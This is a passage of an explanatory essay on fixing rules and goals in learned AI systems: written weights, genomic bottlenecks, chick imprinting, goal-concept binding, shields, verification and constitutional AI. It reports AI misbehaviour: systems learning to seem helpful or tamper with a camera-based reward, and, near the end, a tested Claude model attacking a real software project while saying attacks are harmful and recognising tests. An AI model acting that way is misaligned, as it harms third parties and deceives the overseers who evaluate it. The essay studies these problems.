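| Random noise, a ten-thousandth of the typical weight | 5% |
| PPO, first checkpoint | 4% |
| Random change of the same size as PPO's | 6% |

Any change of that size is therefore enough to ruin these networks, even if PPO learns nothing wrong. The zeros are a large part of the reason, because noise turns thousands of missing connections into weak ones. When Lehmann applied the smallest noise only to nonzero weights, success fell to 45% instead of 31%.

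Lehmann then asked for weights that could withstand noise. Two of the three writers produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but PPO's first update to these networks was also 10 to 100 times larger and still removed most of their success. A simpler algorithm taking much smaller steps preserved more of the original skill, though success still fell to 22–25%.

The opposite approach also failed. Lehmann kept the networks Astra had designed, but replaced their weights with random ones and trained them on the shown levels. The retrained networks solved 1% of the held-out levels, compared with 89% with Astra's weights. In many of them the gradient was zero, so gradient descent could not adjust the weights.

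Encoding a rule more firmly in a network's weights can make the rule harder to revise, as KBANN's arithmetic shows. When the total input to its logistic unit is 2, the unit's slope is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.1, so an example that contradicts the rule can change the weights feeding into the unit. If every weight and the bias were 100 times larger, the unit would follow the same rule more exactly, but the total would be 200 and the slope practically zero. In a network with several layers, almost no correction could then pass back through that unit.

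These results cover only one kind of later learning. The PPO experiment rests mainly on three or four games, because the written networks barely worked on the others before training. Some training runs rewarded progress towards a solution and others rewarded only finishing a level, but each level still ends in success or failure. Lehmann thinks this makes the games a poor test of combining written weights with reinforcement learning. Training on labelled examples, as KBANN did, or on tasks that naturally give frequent rewards might go better. But at present, a designer can't write a network's weights, train it with standard reinforcement learning and expect the original behaviour to survive.

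### Keeping written and learned parts separate

Written and learned weights combine better when neither can interfere with the other. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had a Claude agent add units to small, trained language models. Each addition has a gate, a number that multiplies its output. When the input isn't relevant, the gate is exactly zero, so the addition doesn't change what the model calculates.

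With this method, the agent enabled two models to multiply numbers of up to 20 digits exactly, although it could run them only on numbers of up to 6 digits. Both scored 100% on the longer numbers in the final test, while a small add-on trained on the same amount of practice data scored at most 2.1%. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, modules for six reasoning tasks together raised the score on a broader test from 19.95 to 41.05, above that of a model from the same family with more than four times as many parameters. Predictions on over a million tokens of unrelated text did not change.

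This goes beyond the Qwen edit, because the models previously couldn't do such multiplication, even when reasoning step by step. But the agent had a good deal of help. For three of the five main tasks, its manual described designs that had already worked, and in 21 of 55 sessions the agent used small numerical searches to set some of the weights.

The rules the agent wrote can also have unexpected limits. In a separate experiment on addition, every module scored 100% on random numbers with up to 30 digits, but the agent reported that a long run of columns whose digits add up to 9 could make a module fail. In 55,555,555 + 44,444,445, for example, a carry from the last column has to pass through all the others. Random numbers rarely produce such a run, so an ordinary test would probably miss the problem.

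In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim used a language model to write a program that turned statistics from a large body of text into tables, which make up 97% of the new model's stored data. Kim then used gradient descent to train a network of 103 million parameters that could read the tables but not change them. The resulting model had a perplexity of 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a model with the same number of trained parameters and no tables. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The tables contain word statistics, not rules of behaviour, but the result shows that a network can learn to use information written in advance.

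Both methods protect the written part from training, so experience can't correct it. If the agent's multiplication module contains an error, more training of the original model won't fix it. KBANN left its rules unprotected, so training could improve them but could also overwrite them. A designer who wants to be sure a built-in rule survives training therefore has to freeze it, and has to make sure it is correct beforehand.

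## How could inborn goals attach to learned concepts?

Freezing a goal protects it from training, but a goal such as "help people" also has to connect with whatever the system learns about people. The designer writes the goal before the system has learned the concepts in it, and can't predict what form those concepts will take. A similar problem arises in animals, because genes shape an animal's drives before it has learned about the things it will want. Much of the evidence therefore comes from biology.

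### A reward for helping a person

Suppose a designer wants to reward a robot whenever it helps a person. The robot's network starts with random weights, so nothing in it represents a person yet. The software that computes the reward needs an input. It could use the camera's pixels, whose positions the designer knows, but nobody can write a rule that identifies a person from pixels. It could instead use the network's own concept of a person, but the designer doesn't know where in the network that concept will form.

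A three-unit network might represent a person as the pattern (0.8, −0.6, 0) after one training run. A detector that uses the same three numbers as weights gives this pattern a score of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. A second run starts from different random weights and produces the pattern (0, 0.6, 0.8) for a person. The same detector gives this pattern a score of −0.36, so a robot using the second network would get no reward for helping anyone.

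The designer's goal refers to states of the world, but the network has its own internal states. The designer still needs a function that translates the network's states into the terms of the goal. Reasoning shortcuts show that a network can perform well even when the translation is wrong.

### How little a genome can list

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own. But the human genome is much too small to list the brain's connections:

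1. The genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in all.
2. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections.
3. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A list of every connection in the human brain would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, though Zador says at least a million. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The full list would fit in the genome of a small worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. In larger animals, the genome has to contain rules for wiring instead, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which can produce a grid of any size.

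*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tests how much skill can pass through such a bottleneck. Each unit in the main network has a label made of 0s and 1s. A much smaller "genomic" network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. The researchers trained the main network briefly, trained the genomic network to reproduce its weights, restarted the main network from the reproduced weights, and repeated the cycle.

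| Task | Compression | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random weights would score 10% on either task. Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah earned its reward for moving forward. With ordinary networks, the cheetah often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, while with networks compressed about fivefold, it ran normally from the start. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that an error which survives such compression probably reflects something fundamental about the task rather than a quirk of training. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found that weights generated this way stayed simple as the researchers added tasks, whereas directly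 trained weights became more complex for the latest tasks.

These experiments show how a skill could be inborn, but they don't solve the designer's problem. The pixels and the ten answers keep the same positions in every generation, so the genomic network never has to find a concept that has moved. It also copies what the previous generation learned, which genes can't do. The inborn skill was also narrow, since a network that started with the digit weights learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights.

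### What newly hatched chicks prefer

Chicks have an inborn preference that guides later learning. In filial imprinting, a young bird becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching, usually its mother, and follows it. In laboratories, chicks have imprinted on plastic cylinders and red boxes.

*Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara, 2019) examines what chicks prefer before any visual learning. The researchers hatched chicks in darkness and kept them there for two days. They played music to the chicks on the first day, because the preference appears only after some kind of stimulation. Each chick then spent half an hour in a running wheel between two objects.

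| Choice | Chicks that preferred the first object | Average share of running towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Stuffed hen, or pieces of one in random order | 10 of 12 | 63% |
| Stuffed chick, or pieces of one in random order | 8 of 10 | 60% |
| Duck with its head visible, or with its head covered | 10 of 11 | 66% |
| Polecat with its head visible, or with its head covered | 7 of 14 | 50% |

The preference is crude, since a duck's head attracts chicks about as well as a hen's. The polecat result is harder to interpret, because chicks in an earlier experiment approached a stuffed polecat as readily as a hen. Rosa-Salva and colleagues suggest that fear of a predator may have cancelled the attraction in their own test, but with so few birds they regard the question as open. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that chicks also approached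 moving dots that traced an animal's walk, even when the animal was a cat.

In the theory McCabe (2026) reviews in *Filial Imprinting*, an inborn preference brings the chick close to an animal, and the chick then learns what that animal looks like through imprinting. McCabe describes chicks that spent 200 minutes with one stuffed fowl and could then tell it from another with similar plumage. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that chicks become more strongly attached to objects they were already inclined to approach.

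The two processes also depend on different parts of the brain. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, damage to one forebrain region largely erased learned preferences for boxes and cylinders but only partly erased the preference for a stuffed fowl. Indirect evidence in *The Evolution of Social Orienting* suggests that the inborn preference relies on a visual pathway outside the forebrain.

A chick's genome only has to produce a rough detector for heads, connected to the eyes, and a learning process that attaches to whatever the detector finds, so it doesn't need to describe the chick's mother.

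### A steering system that trains a learning system

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that human motivation works in a similar way. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* (last revised in January 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains hard-wired circuits for drives such as hunger. "Thought assessors" sit between the two and learn to predict what information the steering subsystem will need.

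For imprinting in geese, the proposal goes like this:

1. A simple hard-wired image processor detects something roughly like a mother.
2. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, each detection sends a training signal to an assessor reserved for "mother". The signal means that whatever the learning subsystem currently represents should get a high score.
3. The assessor adjusts its connections to give that score.
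4. After 16 hours the training signal stops, so the assessor keeps its settings.
5. The assessor's output runs along a fixed line to the steering subsystem, which rewards the gosling for being near its mother and for planning to get there.

This would also work for the two robots. Suppose an assessor starts with weights of zero and changes each weight by error × input. When a crude detector first signals "person", the target score is 1 and the output is 0, so the error is 1 and the weights become a copy of the current pattern, which is (0.8, −0.6, 0) in the first robot and (0, 0.6, 0.8) in the second. Both assessors now give a person a score of 1. The designer needed to know only where the assessor's output would go, not what either pattern would be.

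Drives such as the desire to feel liked are harder to explain, because being liked has no particular look or sound. Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. No simple detector could recognise that implication. Byrnes suggests that the brain reuses assessors trained on a person's own feelings. The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched", so an assessor that predicts your own cringing also responds weakly when he is punched. This gives the steering subsystem a signal about someone else's feelings that hard-wired circuits can use. The same signal could also produce unkind reactions, such as envy.

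Byrnes presents these as sketches and admits he has not read the imprinting literature deeply. The chick experiments fit the first sketch well. There is less evidence for the second, which rests mostly on introspection and the lack of a better idea.

The whole account also assumes that the cortex starts without knowledge, which many scientists reject. Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists among them in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. If they are right that evolution supplies some of the cortex's concepts, genes could refer to those concepts more easily.

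### What genes can't point to

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, draws a stronger conclusion from the same problem in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). People learn the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain. Turner infers that genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear. He applies the same argument to thoughts about family, seeking power and cheating on a partner.

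Turner argues that inborn goals can't rely on concepts forming in roughly the same place in everyone, because the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit that checked the usual place for "person" would miss it in their brains, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone.

This is good evidence against fixed locations, but a circuit might find a concept in other ways. One commenter suggested using its distances from other concepts, much as researchers have matched words with images by comparing similarities. Another suggested using examples. Genes could encode a few rough cues for death, such as that it follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep, and a circuit could pick the learned concept that fits them best. Turner accepts that such mechanisms are possible but puts the chance that genes reach several interesting concepts at 3%, after earlier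 estimates of 4% and 8%. These numbers are guesses, and nobody has shown that the brain performs such a search.

Neither Turner nor Byrnes thinks genes can find a learned concept by its location, but both think genes can attach rewards to sensory signals, whose positions are predictable. Turner's example is a hard-wired detector for cute faces. They differ mainly in emphasis. Turner expects fairly simple inborn circuits and a lot of general learning, while Byrnes expects a specific circuit behind each social drive.

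Part of the wider dispute concerns the word "directly". Several commenters cite imprinting as a case where genes do access a learned concept. Turner replies that imprinting starts from something the bird can see, so the information was always accessible. Others point to signals from inside the body. Circuits for hunger and fear are older than the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting their signals, so a concept such as "dangerous stranger" is connected to fear from the beginning. Turner agrees that the essay should have discussed this.

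*The heritability of human values* criticises Turner's view from the perspective of behaviour genetics. But evidence that values run in families for genetic reasons doesn't show how the genes affect values. A gene that makes praise slightly more rewarding could influence a person's politics without any circuit that detects political thoughts. A gene that changed only how people think about power would be much stronger evidence against Turner.

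### When the model of the world changes

Even a goal that has found the right concept can lose it again. In 2011 Peter de Blanc described what happens when an agent defines its goal in one model of the world and then replaces that model with a better one. The old goal may have no clear meaning in the new model, a situation de Blanc called an ontological crisis. (An ontology here is the set of things that a model says exist.)

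A common example is a system whose goal is to make diamonds, which its programmers define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the system starts describing matter as quantum fields, its model may no longer contain anything labelled "carbon atom". The ontology identification problem is to find what in the new model corresponds to the objects the goal refers to.

De Blanc proposed finding a mapping between the old and new models that makes their predictions agree as closely as possible, then using it to translate the goal. Suppose a robot's old model has two places, "indoors" with a value of 1 and "outdoors" with a value of 0. Its new model has a kitchen, a porch and a garden. If the best mapping treats the kitchen as indoors, the porch as half indoors and half outdoors, and the garden as outdoors, then the kitchen gets a value of 1, the porch 0.5 and the garden 0.

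This method can't determine the porch's value. The porch should be worth 1 if the owner wanted the robot to stay dry, but close to 0 if the owner wanted it to stay warm. The old goal doesn't specify which the owner wanted, because nothing in the old model required distinguishing these aims. Symmetry is also a problem. If the house has two identical rooms and the goal concerns only one, the mapping that swaps them predicts as well as the correct one.

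One commenter on Turner's essay proposed avoiding the crisis by building in a coarse model that learning may refine but not replace. Every new state would then belong to an old one, so the reward would always have a value. This works if "indoors" divides into a kitchen and a hall, but not if a discovery cuts across the original boundary, as the porch does. Someone would also have to write a coarse model that already included people.

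People seem to cope with such changes quite well. Someone who learns that dogs consist of cells goes on loving dogs. A reply to one of the comments suggests that people never rely on a single model, so their values are already spread across several by the time they learn about cells. But some people have a moral crisis when physics makes them doubt free will, so the human method isn't completely reliable.

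### Crude detectors plus learning

The first way to connect a goal with a concept is to build a crude detector and let learning refine it, as happens in chicks. This is the only method with a long record of working in animals. It is also known to fail when the wrong object appears during the critical period, as when a gosling follows a boot. Keeping a robot's early surroundings simple would reduce that risk.

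Drift is a more serious problem for a system that keeps learning. Suppose the first robot's assessor stops updating at (0.8, −0.6, 0), and further learning gradually changes the network's pattern for a person to (0, 0.6, 0.8). The score for a person falls from 1 to −0.36, although the robot still recognises people. To address this problem, Byrnes considered having the assessor train itself whenever it was more than 95% confident. That might keep the assessor responding to the mother, or it might lead it to respond to patterns in noise.

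Evolution's methods also don't have to be as reliable as a designer's. They only have to work in enough animals to keep the species going. Some people, for example, don't care about others.

### Finding the concept after training

Unlike evolution, a designer can train the network first, search it for the concept, and then connect the goal to what the search finds. This is realistic for some concepts, since probes have already recovered the state of an Othello board from a network's internal vectors.

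Byrnes doubts that it can be the whole solution. Some of what a capable system learns may be hard to describe, like the many small habits of a charismatic salesperson. A large model would contain millions of items to check. The system would also keep changing, so its developers would have to pause it repeatedly, and a less careful competitor might not bother. The last two objections are stronger than the first, since a designer needs to find only the concepts in the goal, not understand everything else.

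A probe can also find the wrong concept. "The person is safe" and "the person looks safe on camera" are either both true or both false in almost every ordinary example, so a probe trained on ordinary examples could learn to detect either one. The error matters more once the probe's score is used as a reward, because the system then learns to do whatever raises that score. If the probe detects "looks safe on camera", tampering with the camera would raise the score as well as protecting the person would.

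### Learning the goal from people

In the third method, people compare examples of the system's behaviour, and a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward, so the goal isn't fixed in advance. Developers of language models use versions of this method.

Training a system on judges' approval can teach it to please the judges instead of helping anyone. Suppose judges watch 100 videos of a robot. The robot helps in 90 and only appears to help in the other 10, but the judges approve of all 100. The concept "appears to help" then fits every judgement, while "helps" fits only 90. More videos of the same kind would strengthen the wrong concept. Judges could correct this by checking afterwards whether the person was better off, but such checks are slow and sometimes impossible.

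Language models have an important advantage here because they learn concepts before people start giving them feedback. By then, they have been trained on a great deal of text about people and about helping them. The feedback has to select an existing concept, which should take far fewer examples than creating one.

Byrnes accepts that current models mostly follow instructions sensibly but doesn't expect this to carry over to brain-like systems. He thinks language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating people, which makes them easier to direct but prevents them from working things out far beyond what people already know. That limit looks doubtful now that a language model has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The claim about imitation is also weaker than it was, because developers increasingly train models by reinforcement on tests and proofs.

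Reinforcement learning remains a concern because a system that searches for high rewards will also find the cases where the reward doesn't match the intended goal. If the system learns concepts first, it will probably have the right one available, but feedback can select that concept only if the judges can distinguish it from the alternatives.

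## Can written rules guarantee what a learned system does?

A designer who can't be sure that training selected the right goal can still try to control what the system does. They can encourage the system to follow a rule by rewarding it for compliance or penalising it for violations during training, or they can enforce the rule by checking every output and blocking those that break it. Marra and colleagues stress the difference because a system can learn to break a rule when other rewards outweigh the penalty, whereas a check blocks the output regardless of the reward.

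Suppose a delivery drone can take a short route between two buildings or a long one around them. The short route earns 0.1 more reward but carries a 5% chance of a crash. If the penalty for a crash is 1, the average loss from crashing is 0.05, so reinforcement learning favours the short route. Raising the penalty to 3 makes the average loss 0.15 and reverses the choice. But the drone has to crash a few times to learn how likely a crash is, and the right penalty depends on all the other rewards in the task.

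### How a shield works

A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces actions that would break a specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to systems that learn by trial and error. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the agent's unsafe choices.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the calculation with a drone on a windy grid. In a smaller version, a building fills column 4 in rows A and B, and everything from row C northwards is open. The drone can fly north or east, but the wind may turn either move into a diagonal one to the north-east. The shield's designer computes the safe actions like this:

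1. Mark the building's cells as unsafe.
2. Find any cell where every action could end in a marked cell, and mark it as dangerous. Cell 3A is one, because flying east hits the building and flying north might, if the wind pushes the drone into 4B.
3. Repeat until no more cells qualify. Here, none do.
4. In each remaining cell, allow only the actions that can't lead to a marked cell.

| Cell | Flying north leads to | Flying east leads to | Allowed |
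|---|---|---|---|
| 3A | 3B or the building | the building | neither |
| 3B | 3C or 4C | the building or 4C | north |
| 2A | 2B or 3B | 3A or 3B | north |
| 2B | 2C or 3C | 3B or 3C | both |

The shield forbids flying east from 2A. That move can't itself cause a crash, but it could leave the drone in 3A with no safe way out.

A designer who accepts some risk can use probabilities instead. If the wind diverts 5% of moves, flying north from 3A has a 5% chance of a crash. Flying east from 2A leads to 3A 95% of the time, so its risk is 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%, assuming the drone flies as safely as possible afterwards. A shield with a 5% limit allows that move, but one with a 3% limit blocks it.

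Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about flying safely afterwards creates a loophole. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of disaster each time, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the action at every step because the agent could still be careful from then on. An agent that takes the action four times has a 34% chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴).

### What shields achieve

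Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block. Without a shield, the car improved but was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield, it learned faster and never crashed. In one of their grid worlds, heavy penalties kept the unshielded agent from reaching the highest reward, but the shielded agent reached it.

The shield has to stay on after training. If it replaces an unsafe action and the agent receives the reward for the replacement, the agent isn't trained to stop choosing the unsafe one. Penalising the agent for each correction helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will learn to avoid every unsafe action.

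Könighofer and colleagues tested shields with three different risk limits on a drone that had to deliver a package in wind. With limits of 3% and 5%, the drone learned faster and earned a higher reward than with no shield. The shield that allowed no risk sent the drone the long way round a building, which lowered its final reward.

Larger problems are harder to shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) reports tests of a shield in the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. The shield's model left out the dots, which cut the number of possible states in a full-sized maze from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². Even then, the shield could look only ten steps ahead.

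| Maze and ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Time to build shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 | 10 minutes |
| 17×6, two | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 | 18 minutes |
| 17×10, three | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 | 1 hour |
| 27×25, four | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 | 5.5 hours |

In the largest maze, the shield often kept the player alive long enough to collect more dots, but several ghosts could still surround the player over more than ten steps.

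Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, released software that connects shields to standard training programs. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, so a good reward did not show that the agent was safe. The software works only for small numbers of states and requires a model of the environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the need for a model by learning its probabilities from data, but the resulting guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

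### The pedestrian the detector missed

A shield on a real car acts on the car's sensor data. Suppose a shield provably never lets the car cross in front of a detected pedestrian. The proof applies to the symbol "pedestrian", so it doesn't cover a person the detector misses.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured how often eight detectors missed people in a set of street images with about 195,000 pedestrians. The best detector missed 5.63% of them when detections below 25% confidence were discarded. The shield can't react to a pedestrian the detector misses, so a car that relied entirely on the shield to stop for people would fail to stop for about 56 of every 1,000, even though the proof would still be correct.

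The designer can lower the confidence threshold. Keeping every detection, however doubtful, reduced the miss rate to 1.20%, but a shield that acts on all of them will often brake when no one is there.

These figures exaggerate the danger in one respect, because many of the missed people were far away or partly hidden. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) looked separately at 348 clearly visible people within about 22 metres, roughly the braking distance at 30 km/h. At a low enough threshold, 37 of their 44 detectors found all 348, and the other seven each missed one (0.29%). But even the best of these settings produced about one false detection for every two images. By a standard statistical rule, a detector that found all 348 people could still have a miss rate as high as 0.9%.

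A moving car also takes many pictures of the same person, but its misses are unlikely to be independent, because whatever hides someone in one picture usually hides them in the next. If they were independent, two pictures would reduce a 5.63% miss rate to about 0.3%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also found that detectors were worse at recognising people seen from the side, which is how a person crossing the road usually appears.

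A shield can take the detector's errors into account. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses labelled data to estimate how often each true situation produces each sensor reading, and calculates a range for each rate. In one of its examples, an action is safe only in situation 1, which has a probability between 40% and 60%. The sensor then gives a reading that occurs 70–90% of the time in situation 1 and 20–40% of the time in situation 2. The probability of situation 1 becomes (0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4), or 54%, in the worst case and 87% in the best case. The shield uses the worst case, so it blocks the action if the designer requires at least 60%.

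On a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera, this shield reduced failures from 35.5% to 25.5% compared with a version that used single estimates instead of ranges. In another 21.5% of runs, it blocked every action, leaving the aircraft stuck. On a task whose sensors gave very little information, it failed in 6% of runs and got stuck in 80%. The guarantee also weakens over time. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being safe, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

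Better detectors and more cautious shields can reduce the risk from missed pedestrians, but the proof still covers only the pedestrians the system detects. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Reasoning shortcuts are a further danger, since a network may have learned the wrong meaning for a symbol.

### Outputs that can't break the rule

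Some networks enforce a rule in their last layer. Chiatti and colleagues describe layers that give zero probability to any combination of outputs that would violate the rule. If the rule is "exactly one of the two is true", the layer gives zero probability to both being true and to neither being true.

| First | Second | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 0.72 | 0.973 |
| false | true | 0.02 | 0.027 |
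| true | true | 0.18 | 0 |
| false | false | 0.08 | 0 |

The layer removes the last two rows and divides the others by their total, 0.74. Semantic loss uses the same total, but only as a training signal. Computing the total exactly for complicated rules runs into the same counting problem as before.

Language models can use a similar method to produce text in a fixed format, such as valid program code. At each step, the software rules out every next piece of text that the format's grammar forbids. This guarantees the format but can distort the content. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and that 1% of its continuations from A and all of its continuations from B would be valid. Only 0.009/0.109, or 8%, of the model's valid answers start with A, but 90% of its answers will start with A if the software removes invalid pieces one step at a time.

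A valid format is also little evidence that the answer is right. An output layer can force a network to output either "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", but it can't ensure that the output is correct.

### Proving things about a network

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a trained network has some property for every input in a given range, including untested inputs. Suppose a network takes one input x between 0.4 and 0.6 and has two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 0.3). Its output is the first unit minus the second, and the aim is to prove that it is always at least 0.2.

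The first unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, so the output must lie between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This isn't enough, because it allows 0.1. The bounds are loose because they combine the first unit's value at one x with the second unit's value at another. Splitting the range at 0.5 fixes the problem. In each half, the same calculation puts the output between 0.2 and 0.4, which completes the proof. (The true output is always 0.3.)

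Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. A common kind of hidden unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns to consider. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They still verified properties of networks that size, taken from a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. Those networks had only five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, so an engineer could state precisely what the network should do for a given range of inputs.

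Verification competitions have since included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But verifiers usually check image networks for a local property, which is that small changes to one particular picture don't change the network's answer. In 2026, Chiatti and colleagues still called the requirements for deep networks notoriously difficult to check.

Stating the property to be proved is often a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. A useful theorem about a pedestrian detector would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian, but nobody can define that set of images in terms of pixels, which is why the detector has to be learned.

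### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending such guarantees to advanced AI. Their approach needs three components:

- A world model describes how the AI system's actions could affect its environment.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

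The shielded drone example has small versions of all three. The world model is the grid and the wind, the specification is "never enter the building", and the verification is the search for dangerous cells.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two for the dangers that matter most. In an August 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that formal proofs are about symbols, so at best they give guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world. For example, a proof that an AI system won't help create a dangerous virus would require a model of what new viruses do in the human body, and biologists have nothing close to that.

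Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, writing that the world model need not be complete and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and where the system is used. The model can also be deliberately pessimistic. The drone's shield, for instance, can be designed for the worst possible wind, without predicting the actual wind. This is a good reply for a drone or a power grid, where engineers know the limits of what can happen. It is much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because a pessimistic model of what a conversation might lead to would forbid almost everything.

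The proposal has attracted support. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme on it under Dalrymple, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes safety by design among its research areas. The latter says that sound models of the physical world "remain challenging to construct". It also suggests turning parts of what a network has learned into verified code, and compares this to a physicist who can write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their own mother.

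Since 2024, AI systems have become very good at producing proofs, which should make the verifier much faster. World models and specifications have improved less, and a faster verifier doesn't help if nobody can state what needs to be proved. In 2026, shields still protect agents only in small simulated environments.

### Principles in ordinary language

Developers of language models mostly encourage the behavior they want without guaranteeing it. In training from human feedback, a network that predicts people's preferences scores each answer. If two answers score 2 and 0, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. The network's loss is −ln 0.88, or 0.13, if people prefer the first answer, and 2.13 if they prefer the second.

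Written principles can replace many of the human comparisons. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which has two stages:

1. The model answers a request, criticises its own answer in light of a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. Training then makes such rewritten answers more likely.
2. The model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices train the network that supplies the scores.

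Unlike shields, this approach can use rules that nobody knows how to formalise. A model trained on a great deal of text about cruelty can apply "don't be cruel" to situations its developers never considered. The approach also needs no formal world model, and developers can change the principles by editing a document and retraining.

Written principles don't guarantee how a learned system will behave. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes "hard constraints", meaning that the text allows no exceptions to them. Training makes violations rarer but not impossible. If one conversation in a million broke a rule, a billion conversations would contain about a thousand violations.

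A model may even understand a rule and break it anyway. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted. The institute replayed the scenario for its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, also published in October.

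A missing concept can't easily explain this, since the model could often judge the attack correctly when asked. That judgement didn't control what the model did during a task. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the test and might not carry over to real use.

The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so the result shows what training achieved without that protection. Developers can add software to enforce rules about actions that software can define exactly. For example, a firewall that allows connections only to an approved list of addresses works regardless of what the model has learned or intends. But it can't enforce "do no harm", because a model can do harm through an approved address.
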